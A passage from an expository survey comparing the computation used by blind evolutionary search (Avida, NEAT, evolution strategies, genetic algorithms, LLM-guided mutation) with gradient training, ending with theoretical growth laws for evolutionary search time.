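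NEAT also evolved networks that compute XOR, one of the harder functions in Avida's list. It succeeded in all 100 runs, taking 4,755 tests on average. This was easy partly because a network's fitness rose as its four outputs came closer to the right answers, whereas an Avida organism got no reward for XOR until all 32 bits were correct.

### The evolution strategy

Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2017 that an older method, the evolution strategy, could handle much larger networks. It keeps one set of weights instead of a population. At each step the computer makes many randomly perturbed copies, tests them all, and moves the weights toward the perturbations that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula:

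gradient of E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) × E[F(θ + σε) × ε]

Here θ is the list of weights, F is the score, and ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the size of the perturbations, and E means the average over all possible perturbations. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the average score changes as that weight increases.

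A network with a single weight shows why the formula works. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the computer tries ε = +1 and ε = −1, which score 10.3 and 9.7. Multiplying each score by its ε gives 10.3 and −9.7, whose average is 0.3. Dividing by 0.1 gives a slope of 3, which matches the 0.6 rise in score over a 0.2 rise in the weight.

With many weights, each test perturbs all of them at once and the score reflects their combined effect. Multiplying the score by one weight's own random number isolates that weight's contribution, but only on average. The effects of the other weights are noise, which cancels out over enough tests. After n tests the computer updates the weights as follows, where α sets the size of the step:

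new θ = θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

The evolution strategy also uses poor scores, because it moves the weights away from perturbations that did worse than the rest. A genetic algorithm that keeps the best 20 of 1,000 networks discards nearly all of that information. Such et al. class the evolution strategy as a gradient-based method for this reason. Its perturbations are still random, so it remains a form of blind search.

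Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train networks on 51 Atari video games, with one billion frames of play for each. Training took about an hour per game on 720 processors, or about 720 processor-hours. They compared the results with those of A3C, a reinforcement-learning method in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. A3C uses backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. The evolution strategy did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. It used 3 to 10 times as much play but about a third as much computation per frame, so its total computation was about the same as for a one-day A3C run.

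A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine (198 core-hours), about as long as reinforcement learning took, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores (240 core-hours). The method divides well among processors because each one has to send the others only a score and can regenerate their random numbers itself. At 3 billion cycles per second, 200 core-hours is about 2 × 10^15 cycles, compared with the 3 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^14 estimated earlier for each Avida population that evolved EQU.

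On simpler simulated robots, the evolution strategy needed 0.3 to 7.9 times as many simulation steps as TRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, to match TRPO's final performance.

The design of the network mattered, as the design of the programming language did in Avida. In some Atari games, perturbing the weights of a standard network tended to produce players that always made the same move, whatever was on the screen. The team fixed this with a technique that made the untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the picture. The method was unreliable without this and similar adjustments.

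### A genetic algorithm and random search on Atari

Such and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm on 13 of these games. The table lists their estimates of the computation and includes four of the games. DQN is a reinforcement-learning method that also calculates gradients.

| | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frames of play | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
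| Network computation (1 = a forward pass) | 1.25 billion | 1 billion | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million |
| Time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours | 1 or 4 hours |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |

A forward pass runs the network once to turn the picture on the screen into a choice of move. The one-hour times are for 720 processor cores, and the four-hour times are for a desktop with 48 cores and four graphics processors. The figures for A3C conflict with those of Salimans and colleagues, who report 320 million frames and one day, so the frames and time it needs are uncertain by a factor of three or four.

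Each forward pass uses each of the four million weights in at least one multiplication and one addition, so the genetic algorithm's 250 million passes took at least 2 × 10^15 FLOP, not counting the emulation of the games.

The genetic algorithm, DQN and the evolution strategy each had the best score on three of the 13 games, and A3C had the best score on four. The genetic algorithm's scores improved on every game when it ran six times longer. Those longer runs lasted 348 to 1,834 generations, or 450,000 to 2.4 million games played.

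Random search, which tests networks with random weights and keeps the best, did surprisingly well. It beat DQN on three of the 13 games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. One random network for Frostbite jumped back and forth across moving ice floes to build an igloo, then went inside to collect a large reward. It scored a median of 3,170 over 200 new games, compared with 797 for DQN. Finding that network was lucky, since the typical random-search run on Frostbite scored 1,164.

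When random search does well on a game, good networks are common among random ones, so evolving a player takes little computation mostly because of the game itself. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm overtook DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. It still beat random search on all 13 games, with a statistically significant margin on nine, so selection was contributing. On games like Asterix and Seaquest, random search scored far below the best gradient-based method. For the comparison, Such and colleagues also chose the original DQN over its later, stronger variants.

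The humanoid task took much more computation for the genetic algorithm, which needed about 1,500 generations to reach the score that counts as solving it, compared with about 100 for the evolution strategy. Each generation had 12,500 networks, and each network made five attempts at walking, for a total of around 94 million attempts. The team couldn't explain why the genetic algorithm was so slow on this task when it was so quick on some Atari games.

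They also built a maze in which the robot was rewarded for its straight-line closeness to the goal, but going straight toward the goal led into a dead end. With this reward, the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and two gradient-based methods all failed. The genetic algorithm succeeded when it instead rewarded networks for ending up somewhere that earlier networks had not been. As with the simpler functions in Avida, the choice of reward determined whether the search worked.

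### What a gradient gives for the price of a test

A test in neuroevolution returns one number, the score. Gradient training gets much more information from a similar amount of computation. After a forward pass, it runs a backward pass from the output, which calculates a slope for every weight, showing how much that weight contributed to the error. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, so a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. For a network with four million weights, gradient training therefore calculates four million slopes with roughly the computation of three forward passes.

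The number of tests an evolution strategy needs to estimate a gradient to a given accuracy grows with the number of weights. Suppose the score is a linear function of d weights. With n random perturbations, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient. With four million weights and 10,000 perturbations, the error is about 20 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the gradient's length takes about four million tests, roughly as many as there are weights.

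Evolution roughly matched A3C on Atari despite that unfavorable comparison. A backward pass needs a calculable path from the weights to the score, and a game doesn't provide one. Reinforcement learning uses the backward pass to find out how the weights affect the choice of moves, but it must still estimate from noisy play whether each move helped. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise from sampling moves grows with the number of moves per game, unless the method takes shortcuts that can bias the result. The evolution strategy's noise doesn't grow with the number of moves.

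The gap is much wider when the correct answer is known, as in recognising images or predicting the next word, because the backward pass then gives exact slopes for the examples used. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which an evolution strategy trained a network of about three million weights. It approached the performance of ordinary gradient training, but only with a large enough population, and the paper puts the populations of that period at 10,000 or more. At 10,000 forward passes per update, compared with three for gradient training, each update took over 3,000 times as much computation.

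### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

An evolution strategy can train a large network only if it needs fewer tests than the network has weights. The formula for the error includes d because every weight in the example affects the score independently. If only k independent combinations of the weights affect the score, errors in all other directions leave it unchanged, so the error that matters is (k + 1)/n. The number of tests needed therefore depends on k, the problem's effective dimension.

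Salimans and colleagues use a linear model with one weight per input to show that adding weights does not always make a problem harder for an evolution strategy. If every input appears twice, the model has twice as many weights, but the evolution strategy takes the same path as before once the experimenter scales down the perturbations and the step size. For general problems, the theoretical number of steps is proportional to the number of weights, so only some problems have an effective dimension smaller than the number of weights. In practice, the team got slightly better results on Atari with a larger network than with a smaller one.

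NEAT's results seem to show the opposite, since extra hidden units greatly increased the computation needed to evolve pole balancing. But those units were not duplicates; each helped control the cart, so a random change to any of its weights could upset the balance. NEAT also tests small changes one network at a time, while an evolution strategy averages results over thousands of networks. Adding weights can therefore increase, reduce or not affect the computation needed, depending on what the weights do.

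### Fine-tuning language models

Large language models have billions of weights, and until recently few researchers tried to evolve all of them at once. Earlier work evolved only a small part of a model, such as a final layer with 325 weights, or used a language model to propose mutations to something else.

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train every weight of seven language models, the largest of which had eight billion. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies of the model. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods for language models. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved.

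| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
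| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods had the same number of graded answers to learn from. In most cases the evolution strategy matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than 20% of them, and it needed no backward passes. The comparison somewhat favored reinforcement learning, because the team tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same settings for all models with the evolution strategy.

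However, counting graded answers makes the evolution strategy look more efficient than it is, because graphics processors are fastest when they run many inputs through the same weights, and each perturbed copy has different weights. Countdown is also a narrow test, and reinforcement learning was already known to give inconsistent results on it across models.

If all seven billion weights mattered independently, a gradient estimated from 30 perturbations would have an error about 15,000 times as long as the gradient itself. The method could hardly work unless the effective dimension were very small. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it may be, citing earlier evidence that fine-tuning a language model involves few effective dimensions, but they haven't tested this explanation.

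The starting point probably explains this. Gradient training had already given these models their grasp of language and arithmetic, using far more computation than the fine-tuning did, and the best model solved 31% of the problems before the search began. An evolution strategy that starts there adjusts abilities the network largely has, so we can infer very little from it about how much computation evolving a language model would take. The pretrained model, which serves as the ancestor here, accounts for nearly all of the computation, whereas in Avida, replacing the hand-written ancestor with a random search would have added less than a quarter to the computation needed to evolve EQU.

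### Cheaper tests and training from scratch

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for each test with a method called EGGROLL. A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Perturbing a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns normally takes about 16.8 million random numbers, one for each weight. EGGROLL draws only 8,192, in the form of one random column and one random row, and multiplies them to produce a change for every weight. All the perturbed networks can then share the main calculation, and each adds only a small correction of its own.

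EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights and large populations. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed of running the unperturbed model on the same hardware. EGGROLL also allows much larger populations, up to 1,048,576 in one experiment. The largest population in OpenAI's 2017 work was 1,440 according to Sarkar and colleagues, but 10,000 according to Such and colleagues.

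Perturbations built from a single row and column are very restricted, which might make the estimate noisier. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the extra noise shrinks as the matrix gets wider and is only 0.098% at a width of 4,096, assuming that the score responds roughly linearly to small changes. EGGROLL tests each perturbation in both directions. Their version halves the number of tests by trying only one direction and comparing the score with those of the other perturbations. In 14 fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 14 billion weights, with equal running time, their version was better in 11 and significantly worse in none.

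Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks, a more modest claim than the large margins reported on Countdown. Together, these results support treating evolution strategies as a practical alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning, but they don't establish that evolution strategies generally need less computation.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, which more directly tests what blind search can build. The model used only integer arithmetic, which makes ordinary gradient training awkward. With a population of 1,048,576, it averaged 3.40 bits per byte on new text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a conventional model that the team trained with gradients. The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. Both results are poor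 compared with those of large language models, which need about one bit per byte or less on ordinary text.

Each update also took roughly 350,000 times as much network computation as a gradient update, if every perturbed network processed the same 16 pieces of text as the gradient-trained one. Large populations were necessary, and the team concluded that methods that test only two perturbed copies per update are unsuitable for training from scratch. Other researchers had already used such methods to fine-tune models trained with gradients.

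## Blind mutation compared with other search methods

The comparison with gradient training is one way to measure how much more computation blind mutation uses than a task requires. EQU allows a simpler comparison because the function is so small that a computer can check every possible circuit.

### Checking every circuit

EQU needs at least five NAND operations, so a search can start with circuits of five two-input NAND gates. Each gate takes its inputs from A, B or any earlier gate. The first gate has three possible input pairs: A with A, A with B, and B with B. Its output becomes a third signal for later gates, so the second gate has six possible pairs.

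| Gate | Signals available | Possible pairs of inputs | Different circuits so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 180 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56,700 |

Testing a circuit is quick. *Design of Logic Environments*, a guide from Avida's developers at Devosoft, describes each logic function by the bits it returns for the four possible pairs of inputs. A computer can therefore write A as 0011 and B as 0101, apply each gate to all four positions at once, and check whether the last gate gives 1001, the output of EQU. Each circuit takes five gate operations, so testing all 56,700 circuits takes 283,500.

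Of these circuits, 32 compute EQU. Picking circuits at random would take about 1,800 tries on average to find one, or roughly 9,000 gate operations. Avida used about 2.3 × 10^10 virtual instructions per success, about 80,000 times as many operations as enumerating every circuit.

### Where the factor of 80,000 comes from

Avida tested about 27 million genotypes per success, 470 times the number of circuits. Each genotype took about 890 virtual instructions to test, about 180 times the five gate operations per circuit.

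Self-copying accounts for much of the second factor. At the ancestor's pace, a birth takes 189 virtual instructions, and only about one birth in five produces a new genotype, so each new genotype takes about 890 instructions. If the experimenter's program did the copying and mutated every offspring, running a 50-instruction genome once would take about 50 instructions, or roughly one-eighteenth as many. The remaining factor of ten comes from running a whole program, which also has to read inputs and move data around, instead of five gates.

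The factor of 470 comes from the representation. In the circuit search, every intermediate result is automatically available to later gates, and the last gate's output is the answer. An Avida organism needs the right instructions to keep intermediate results available and to output the answer, and most sequences of instructions compute nothing. There are about 8 × 10^26 programs of 19 instructions, the length of the shortest known EQU program. Even if 10^18 of them performed EQU, finding one by picking programs at random would take about 800 million tries, 30 times as many as Avida needed.

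Random picking works very well for circuits but is probably hopeless for Avida programs. The search for circuits is much shorter mainly because it is known in advance that a circuit of NAND gates is the right thing to look for. Knowing that five gates are enough hardly matters, since checking all the smaller ones as well adds only 2,901 circuits.

Blind mutation can also search circuits represented as connections between NAND gates. *Evolution of Digital Logic Functionality via a Genetic Algorithm* (2009) describes a genetic algorithm that changed these connections and evolved five functions, including EQU, also called XNOR.

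The enumeration also produces less than an Avida run. The case-study lineage came to perform all nine rewarded functions while still copying itself, and its history showed how EQU evolved. The ratio of 80,000 therefore fairly measures how inefficient Avida is at finding a circuit, but it greatly overstates how much of Avida's computation was wasted.

### The comparison by Ewert, Dembski and Marks

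Dembski, the critic of Avida mentioned earlier, made a similar comparison with the engineer Robert Marks and Marks's student Winston Ewert. Their 2009 conference paper was *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*. Dembski (2009), in *Deconstructing Avida*, reproduces its abstract, which reports three main results:

- Avida performed worse without the rewards for simpler functions.
- It performed better when they removed harmful instructions from its language.
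- A simple evolutionary strategy, given only the prior knowledge available to Avida, found EQU "in far fewer instructions".

"Evolutionary strategy" here means a simple mutation and selection procedure, not the method OpenAI used on Atari games. The third result is plausible, given how many of Avida's instructions are used for reproduction. The same group's *Minivida*, a simplified Avida that runs in a web browser, ignores the copying instructions or implements them only partly. It also lets users switch off instructions, most of which EQU doesn't need.

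The three researchers support intelligent design, and they wanted to show that Avida succeeds because its programmers put knowledge into it. They measure this knowledge as active information. If a random guess succeeds with probability p and a particular search succeeds with probability q, then

active information = log₂(q / p)

A random five-gate circuit computes EQU with probability 32/56,700, so a search that always finds EQU has 10.8 bits of active information relative to random guessing. For a search that always finds one particular 19-instruction program in Avida's language, the figure would be 89 bits. The figure for EQU in that language is lower because many different programs compute it. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), replying to a later critique by Ewert, points out that the 23 successful lineages evolved 23 different programs for EQU. The active information also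 depends on the set of candidates that the experimenter chooses to search.

The paper's conclusions list the rewards for simpler functions and the marker that fills the unused part of the ancestor's genome as sources of active information in Avida. The marker is a source because EQU programs use it, and performance by the group's measure fell when they filled the space with either of the other two markers. The group asked researchers who run such simulations to report how hard the problem is and what prior knowledge the search uses. The request is reasonable, and anyone extrapolating from the amount of computation in a run needs the same information.

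The inference to a designer is much weaker. *Winston Ewert, William Dembski, and Robert Marks Publish Mainstream Scientific Paper*, a summary on Marks's website, accuses Avida's programmers of "smuggling in" active information that Darwinian evolution lacks. The argument relies on theorems showing that all possible searches, on average, do no better than blind guessing. In a later paper, the group proved that if a random guess succeeds with probability p, at most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with probability q or more. If a random guess succeeds one time in a million, at most one search in 500,000 succeeds at least half the time.

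The evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied to that later paper in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015). They point out that "all possible searches" includes ones that ignore fitness or move towards lower fitness, so any process that favors fitter variants is far better than the average search. Their example is a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases, which has 3,000 neighbors that differ at one base. An organism that starts at a random sequence and moves once to the fittest neighbor is about 3,000 times as likely as a random guess to be at the fittest sequence of all.

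Even on a landscape where every sequence has a random fitness, English's simulated climbers typically stopped at peaks higher than 99.98% of all points. Real landscapes should be much smoother, because distant parts of an organism mostly interact weakly, so a change in one place doesn't usually alter the effects of changes everywhere else. Felsenstein and English conclude that ordinary physics can supply much or all of the active information.

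Ewert accepted part of this. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes him agreeing that weak long-range interactions should make landscapes somewhat smoother than random ones, and that this would be "a source of some active information". He also noted that his critics did not dispute the theorems, as Felsenstein acknowledged in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), but the two sides disagreed about what the theorems imply.

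These replies answer the argument about design, but they do not refute the claim that a simpler search finds EQU with fewer instructions. The source of the smooth landscape also matters when estimating the computation a search needs. Living things get theirs from physics, but the Avida experimenters had to create one by choosing the language and the rewards. Anyone who wants to evolve something more complicated in a computer would have to do the same.

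### Mutations from a language model

The searches described so far make random changes, even when the representation and rewards are well chosen. Another way to save computation is to make better changes. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model trained on code to propose mutations. Programmers store code on sites such as GitHub with a record of each edit and a short message describing it. A model trained on these records learns to predict the edit a person would make to a given file after writing a given message.

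The team tested this with a program called 4-Parity, which adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs. The first four each gave one of the variables a wrong name, and the fifth changed the division by two to a division by three. Each method then had to fix all the bugs in a single mutation.

The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and with five bugs it never succeeded in 100,000 trials. Simultaneous changes were rare in Avida for the same reason. The language model, with 300 million weights, fixed all five bugs. Its success rate fell only when the team added the fifth, which was not a misnamed variable like the other four. The model can correct any number of misnamed variables as essentially one mistake, whereas random mutation has to fix each one separately.

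The test probably overstates the model's ability. Parity is a standard programming exercise, and people often correct misnamed variables, so the model had most likely seen many similar fixes during training. The team's main experiment used a game called Sodarace, in which two-dimensional robots walk across terrain. The model knew Python well but had seen no Sodarace programs. Starting from one mediocre hand-written design, it produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that output working robots.

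A language model doesn't automatically make good mutations. *Satori-SWE* (2025), which evolves fixes for bugs in real software, also uses a language model because random edits often break the code. Models trained in the usual way, to write a fix from a description of the bug, struggled to improve existing fixes and needed training on that task too.

### AlphaEvolve and Core War

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this approach to mathematics and engineering. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, uses language models to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator, usually supplied by the user. AlphaEvolve has found improved algorithms for scheduling and multiplying matrices.

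AlphaEvolve also depends on much human work that a count of evaluations does not include. Users supply a problem statement, an initial program and the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes that such systems also typically rely on massive proprietary models and significant computing resources. CodeEvolve is open source, and with openly available models it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

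A 2026 experiment with Core War allows a rough count. Random mutation did badly on Avida with Redcode, the game's language. Earlier attempts to evolve warriors, the programs that compete in the game, mostly worked only with a small memory.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and mutate warriors. They ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 warriors written by people.

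| Source of the warriors | Human warriors beaten |
| --- | --- |
| One warrior written by the model, without evolution | 1.7% on average |
| The model's best warriors from eight attempts | 22.1% between them |
| All the evolved warriors | 89.1% between them (96.3% with ties) |
| One evolved warrior | 27.9% on average, with ties |

Selection clearly improved on what the model could write unaided, although the evolutionary search had 1,000 iterations per opponent and the second baseline only eight attempts. Most evolved warriors were specialists that did badly against opponents they hadn't faced. In a further experiment, the team ran 96 searches in which each new warrior also had to beat its predecessors. Warriors got better at beating unfamiliar opponents over the rounds, and one evolved warrior beat 80% of the human warriors.

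As in Avida, a varied population helped. The search kept the best warrior of each behavioral type, defined by how much memory it used and how many processes it started. Progress in each round was significantly worse when the team kept only one warrior overall. But the experiment had no control with random mutations, so it doesn't measure how much computation the language model saved.

If each iteration tests one new warrior, the first experiment tested about 294,000. Each test averages the results of 20 battles of up to 80,000 steps, and both warriors execute one instruction per step. A test therefore uses at most 3.2 million virtual instructions, and a search against one opponent uses at most 3.2 × 10^9. The search total is about a seventh of what Avida used per EQU success, but the tasks are too different for this to be a fair comparison of the methods.

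It also leaves out the language model. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1 mini, but suppose it uses 10 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and each mutation takes 1,000 tokens. A thousand mutations would then require about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, not counting the instructions the model reads each time. The earlier estimate for EQU was 3 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^14 machine cycles per success. Even with a modest model, proposing the mutations probably takes over a hundred times as much computation as the whole Avida search.

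Models could also reduce the computation spent on testing. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could predict 46% of the variation in warriors' general strength from their source code alone. Such a model could discard unpromising warriors before the simulator runs them, though the team has not yet tried this.

### Counting the model's training

Training the language model to make useful edits also took computation. Gradient training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, as much as three forward passes. For a model with 300 million weights, like the one that fixed the parity program, that is 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Training on 10 billion tokens, an illustrative figure, would take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, at least 100,000 times the computation behind one EQU success in Avida.

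Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how many changes the search would otherwise have to make at once. The table uses the earlier estimates of 5.7 × 10^7 births per Avida run and a probability of 10^-4 for each particular change. It assumes that the changes are useless until all are present and that they must all occur in the same copy.

| Particular changes needed at once | Machine cycles for random mutation |
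| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 × 10^13 to 1 × 10^14 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^17 to 1 × 10^18 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^22 |

On these assumptions, training a model would take more computation than random mutation for a single problem that needs two or three simultaneous changes, but less for one that needs four. This treats a machine cycle as roughly equal to a FLOP and ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. The same model can also be used on many problems, which reduces the training computation per problem. Where each change is useful or harmless by itself, random mutation needs far less computation than the table shows, so training a model is harder to justify.

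The calculation also leaves out the training data. Lehman and colleagues' model learned from edits that programmers made using their understanding of the code, so it isn't blind search in the sense used here. Allen and Greaves could fairly reply that such a system draws on accumulated human understanding.

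## How the cost grows with complexity

Avida used about 2.3 × 10^10 virtual instructions per success to evolve EQU, a function that takes five NAND operations. Estimating the computation needed for a function of fifty or five thousand operations also requires a growth law, meaning a rule for how the computation rises as the target becomes more complex. Theorists have derived laws that range from almost no growth to exponential growth, and the differences come mostly from the fitness landscapes they assume.

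### How fast selection can add information

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that selection can add at most about one bit of information to a species per generation, if a generation is the time a population takes to double. If half of the offspring survive, selection can add one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. Harsher selection raises this limit slowly, to five bits if only one in 32 survives.

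The physicist David MacKay examined this limit in a 2003 textbook, using a genome of G bits whose fitness is the number of bits that are right. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. Suppose a fraction f of the bits are right and each copy has μ mutations on average. Without sex, the average number of correct bits rises per generation by roughly

√μ − (2f − 1)μ

The first term is the gain from selecting among mutated variants. The second is the damage from mutations, which hit correct bits more often than wrong ones once f exceeds one half. When three quarters of the bits are correct, the best mutation rate is one per copy, which gains half a bit per generation.

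Sex changes the result because mixing parents' genes produces variation without the damage that mutation causes. In a well-mixed population with 10,000-bit genomes, three quarters of the bits correct, the number of correct bits has a standard deviation of about 43. Keeping the better half of a bell-shaped distribution raises the mean by 0.8 standard deviations, so the population can gain up to about 35 bits in a generation. This gain grows with the square root of the number of bits in the genome.

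Worden argued in 1995 that the one-bit limit holds with or without sex. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), he replied to MacKay's criticism, conceding that his "proof" was not rigorous and that both results depend on the model. But he called MacKay's assumption that fitness adds up across the genome "absurd", and thought it made MacKay's result irrelevant to living species. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, on the Alignment Forum, accepts the square-root rate for random mating and perfect selection, and suggests that Worden's other assumptions may exclude that case.

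The organisms in the 2003 Avida runs reproduced without sex, so the one-bit limit applies. The first organism to perform EQU in the case study needed 27 instructions that had evolved since the ancestor. A position where only one of the 26 possible instructions works holds log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, so those 27 instructions hold at most 127 bits. This calculation uses a standard measure, the number of possible types in bits minus the entropy (unpredictability) of the types present. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, reproductive information, which closely tracks the standard one when types occur at the frequencies expected under natural selection.

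At the ancestor's speed, the lineage took about 4,400 generations to reach EQU, so it gained at most one bit per 34 generations, far below the information bound. That bound implies a minimum time that rises in proportion to complexity, but it ignores the wait for useful mutations, which took up most of the time in Avida's populations.

### Search time and the length of a gene

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how the waiting time depends on the length of the sequence that has to evolve. Their model uses sequences of L letters from a four-letter alphabet, like DNA, and mutations arise one at a time. The target is the set of all sequences that differ from a central one in at most a fraction c of their positions. Sequences outside this set have equal fitness, so the population drifts among them.

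The team proved that the expected time grows exponentially with L if c is below 3/4, and only polynomially (as a fixed power of L) if c is 3/4 or more. The threshold is 3/4 because a random sequence in a four-letter alphabet differs from any given one at about three quarters of its positions. For example, a sequence of 1,000 letters that differs from the centre at 500 has 3,000 possible single mutations. Of these, 500 bring it closer, 1,500 take it further away and 1,000 do neither, so a random mutation is three times as likely to move it away from the centre as towards it.

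*Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, the paper's supplement, gives the expected number of steps:

| Length of sequence | c = 1/3 | c = 1/2 | c = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 183 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 × 10^170 | 1.3 × 10^65 | 2,666 |

For the middle column, picking sequences at random would take about 1.5 × 10^7 tries at length 100 and about 8 × 10^63 at length 1,000, so drift on a flat landscape is somewhat worse than guessing. Chatterjee and colleagues calculated that even 10^24 independent searches, run in parallel for 10^14 generations each, would have less than one chance in 10^26 of a single success in the middle column's 1,000-letter case.

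A fitness slope towards the target greatly shortens the search, but only if it extends far enough. If each step towards the centre raises fitness by 1% across the whole sequence space, a population of 500 gets within about 2% of the centre in polynomial time. If the slope starts only at half the maximum distance, the population must first drift to the slope's edge, and the search again takes about 10^65 steps for a sequence of 1,000 letters.

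The team's proposed solution is a regeneration process, in which gene duplication keeps producing new starting sequences only k mutations from the target. Most searches drift away from the target, but about L × (4L)^k searches are enough for one to succeed, where L is the length of the gene. When L is 1,000 letters, that is 4 million searches for k = 1, 1.6 × 10^10 for k = 2 and 6.4 × 10^13 for k = 3.

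The biologist Claus Wilke, who co-wrote the Avida study of harmful mutations with Covert, criticized the exponential claim in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). He compared it to the creationist argument that a tornado in a junkyard won't assemble an airliner. He accepted the mathematics but objected that the answer depends on the assumed landscape, and that Chatterjee et al.'s paper amounts to saying evolution succeeds where the landscape makes success possible. He pointed out that on a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, the time grows only with the logarithm of the target's size.

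*There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gives an example in which 20,000 genes have to change and one variant in 40 is advantageous at each gene. Getting every gene right at once would take 40^20,000, or about 10^32,041, trials (the post gives the exponent as 34,040). If selection instead keeps each improvement while the other genes go on varying, about 20,000 × (39/40)^t genes remain unimproved after t rounds. This number falls below one after about 391 rounds, and doubling the number of genes would add only about 27 more.

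Chatterjee and colleagues anticipated part of Wilke's objection by counting every sequence on the slope up to a sufficiently high peak as part of the target. Their flat landscape therefore doesn't assume that peaks have no slopes, but their proof can't show whether slopes in real landscapes extend far enough. The 2003 Avida experiment, which Wilke cites against them, had no such slope towards EQU itself. It rewarded functions a few mutations apart, which is closer to the regeneration process.

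Applying this theory still requires measuring the gap between one useful sequence and the next. In the waiting-time calculation for EQU, each additional change that had to occur in the same copy multiplied the number of births needed by 10,000. In the regeneration example, the factor is 4,000. Evolving ten times as many functions, spaced equally far apart, might therefore take about ten times the computation, but widening every gap by one such change might take thousands of times as much. Wilke calls the distance between high-fitness forms the main open problem in evolutionary biology, and no growth law for complex functions is possible without knowing that distance.

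### Why selection can't find a hidden parity function

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) examines which functions could evolve in a reasonable time. In its model, an organism has to respond correctly to conditions described by n yes-or-no variables. Its score is the share of conditions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so it runs from −1 to 1. Each generation tests a limited number of mutants on a limited sample of conditions, then adopts one that scores noticeably better or, failing that, one that scores about the same. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any target in the class, from any starting point, with a population and number of generations that grow only polynomially with n.

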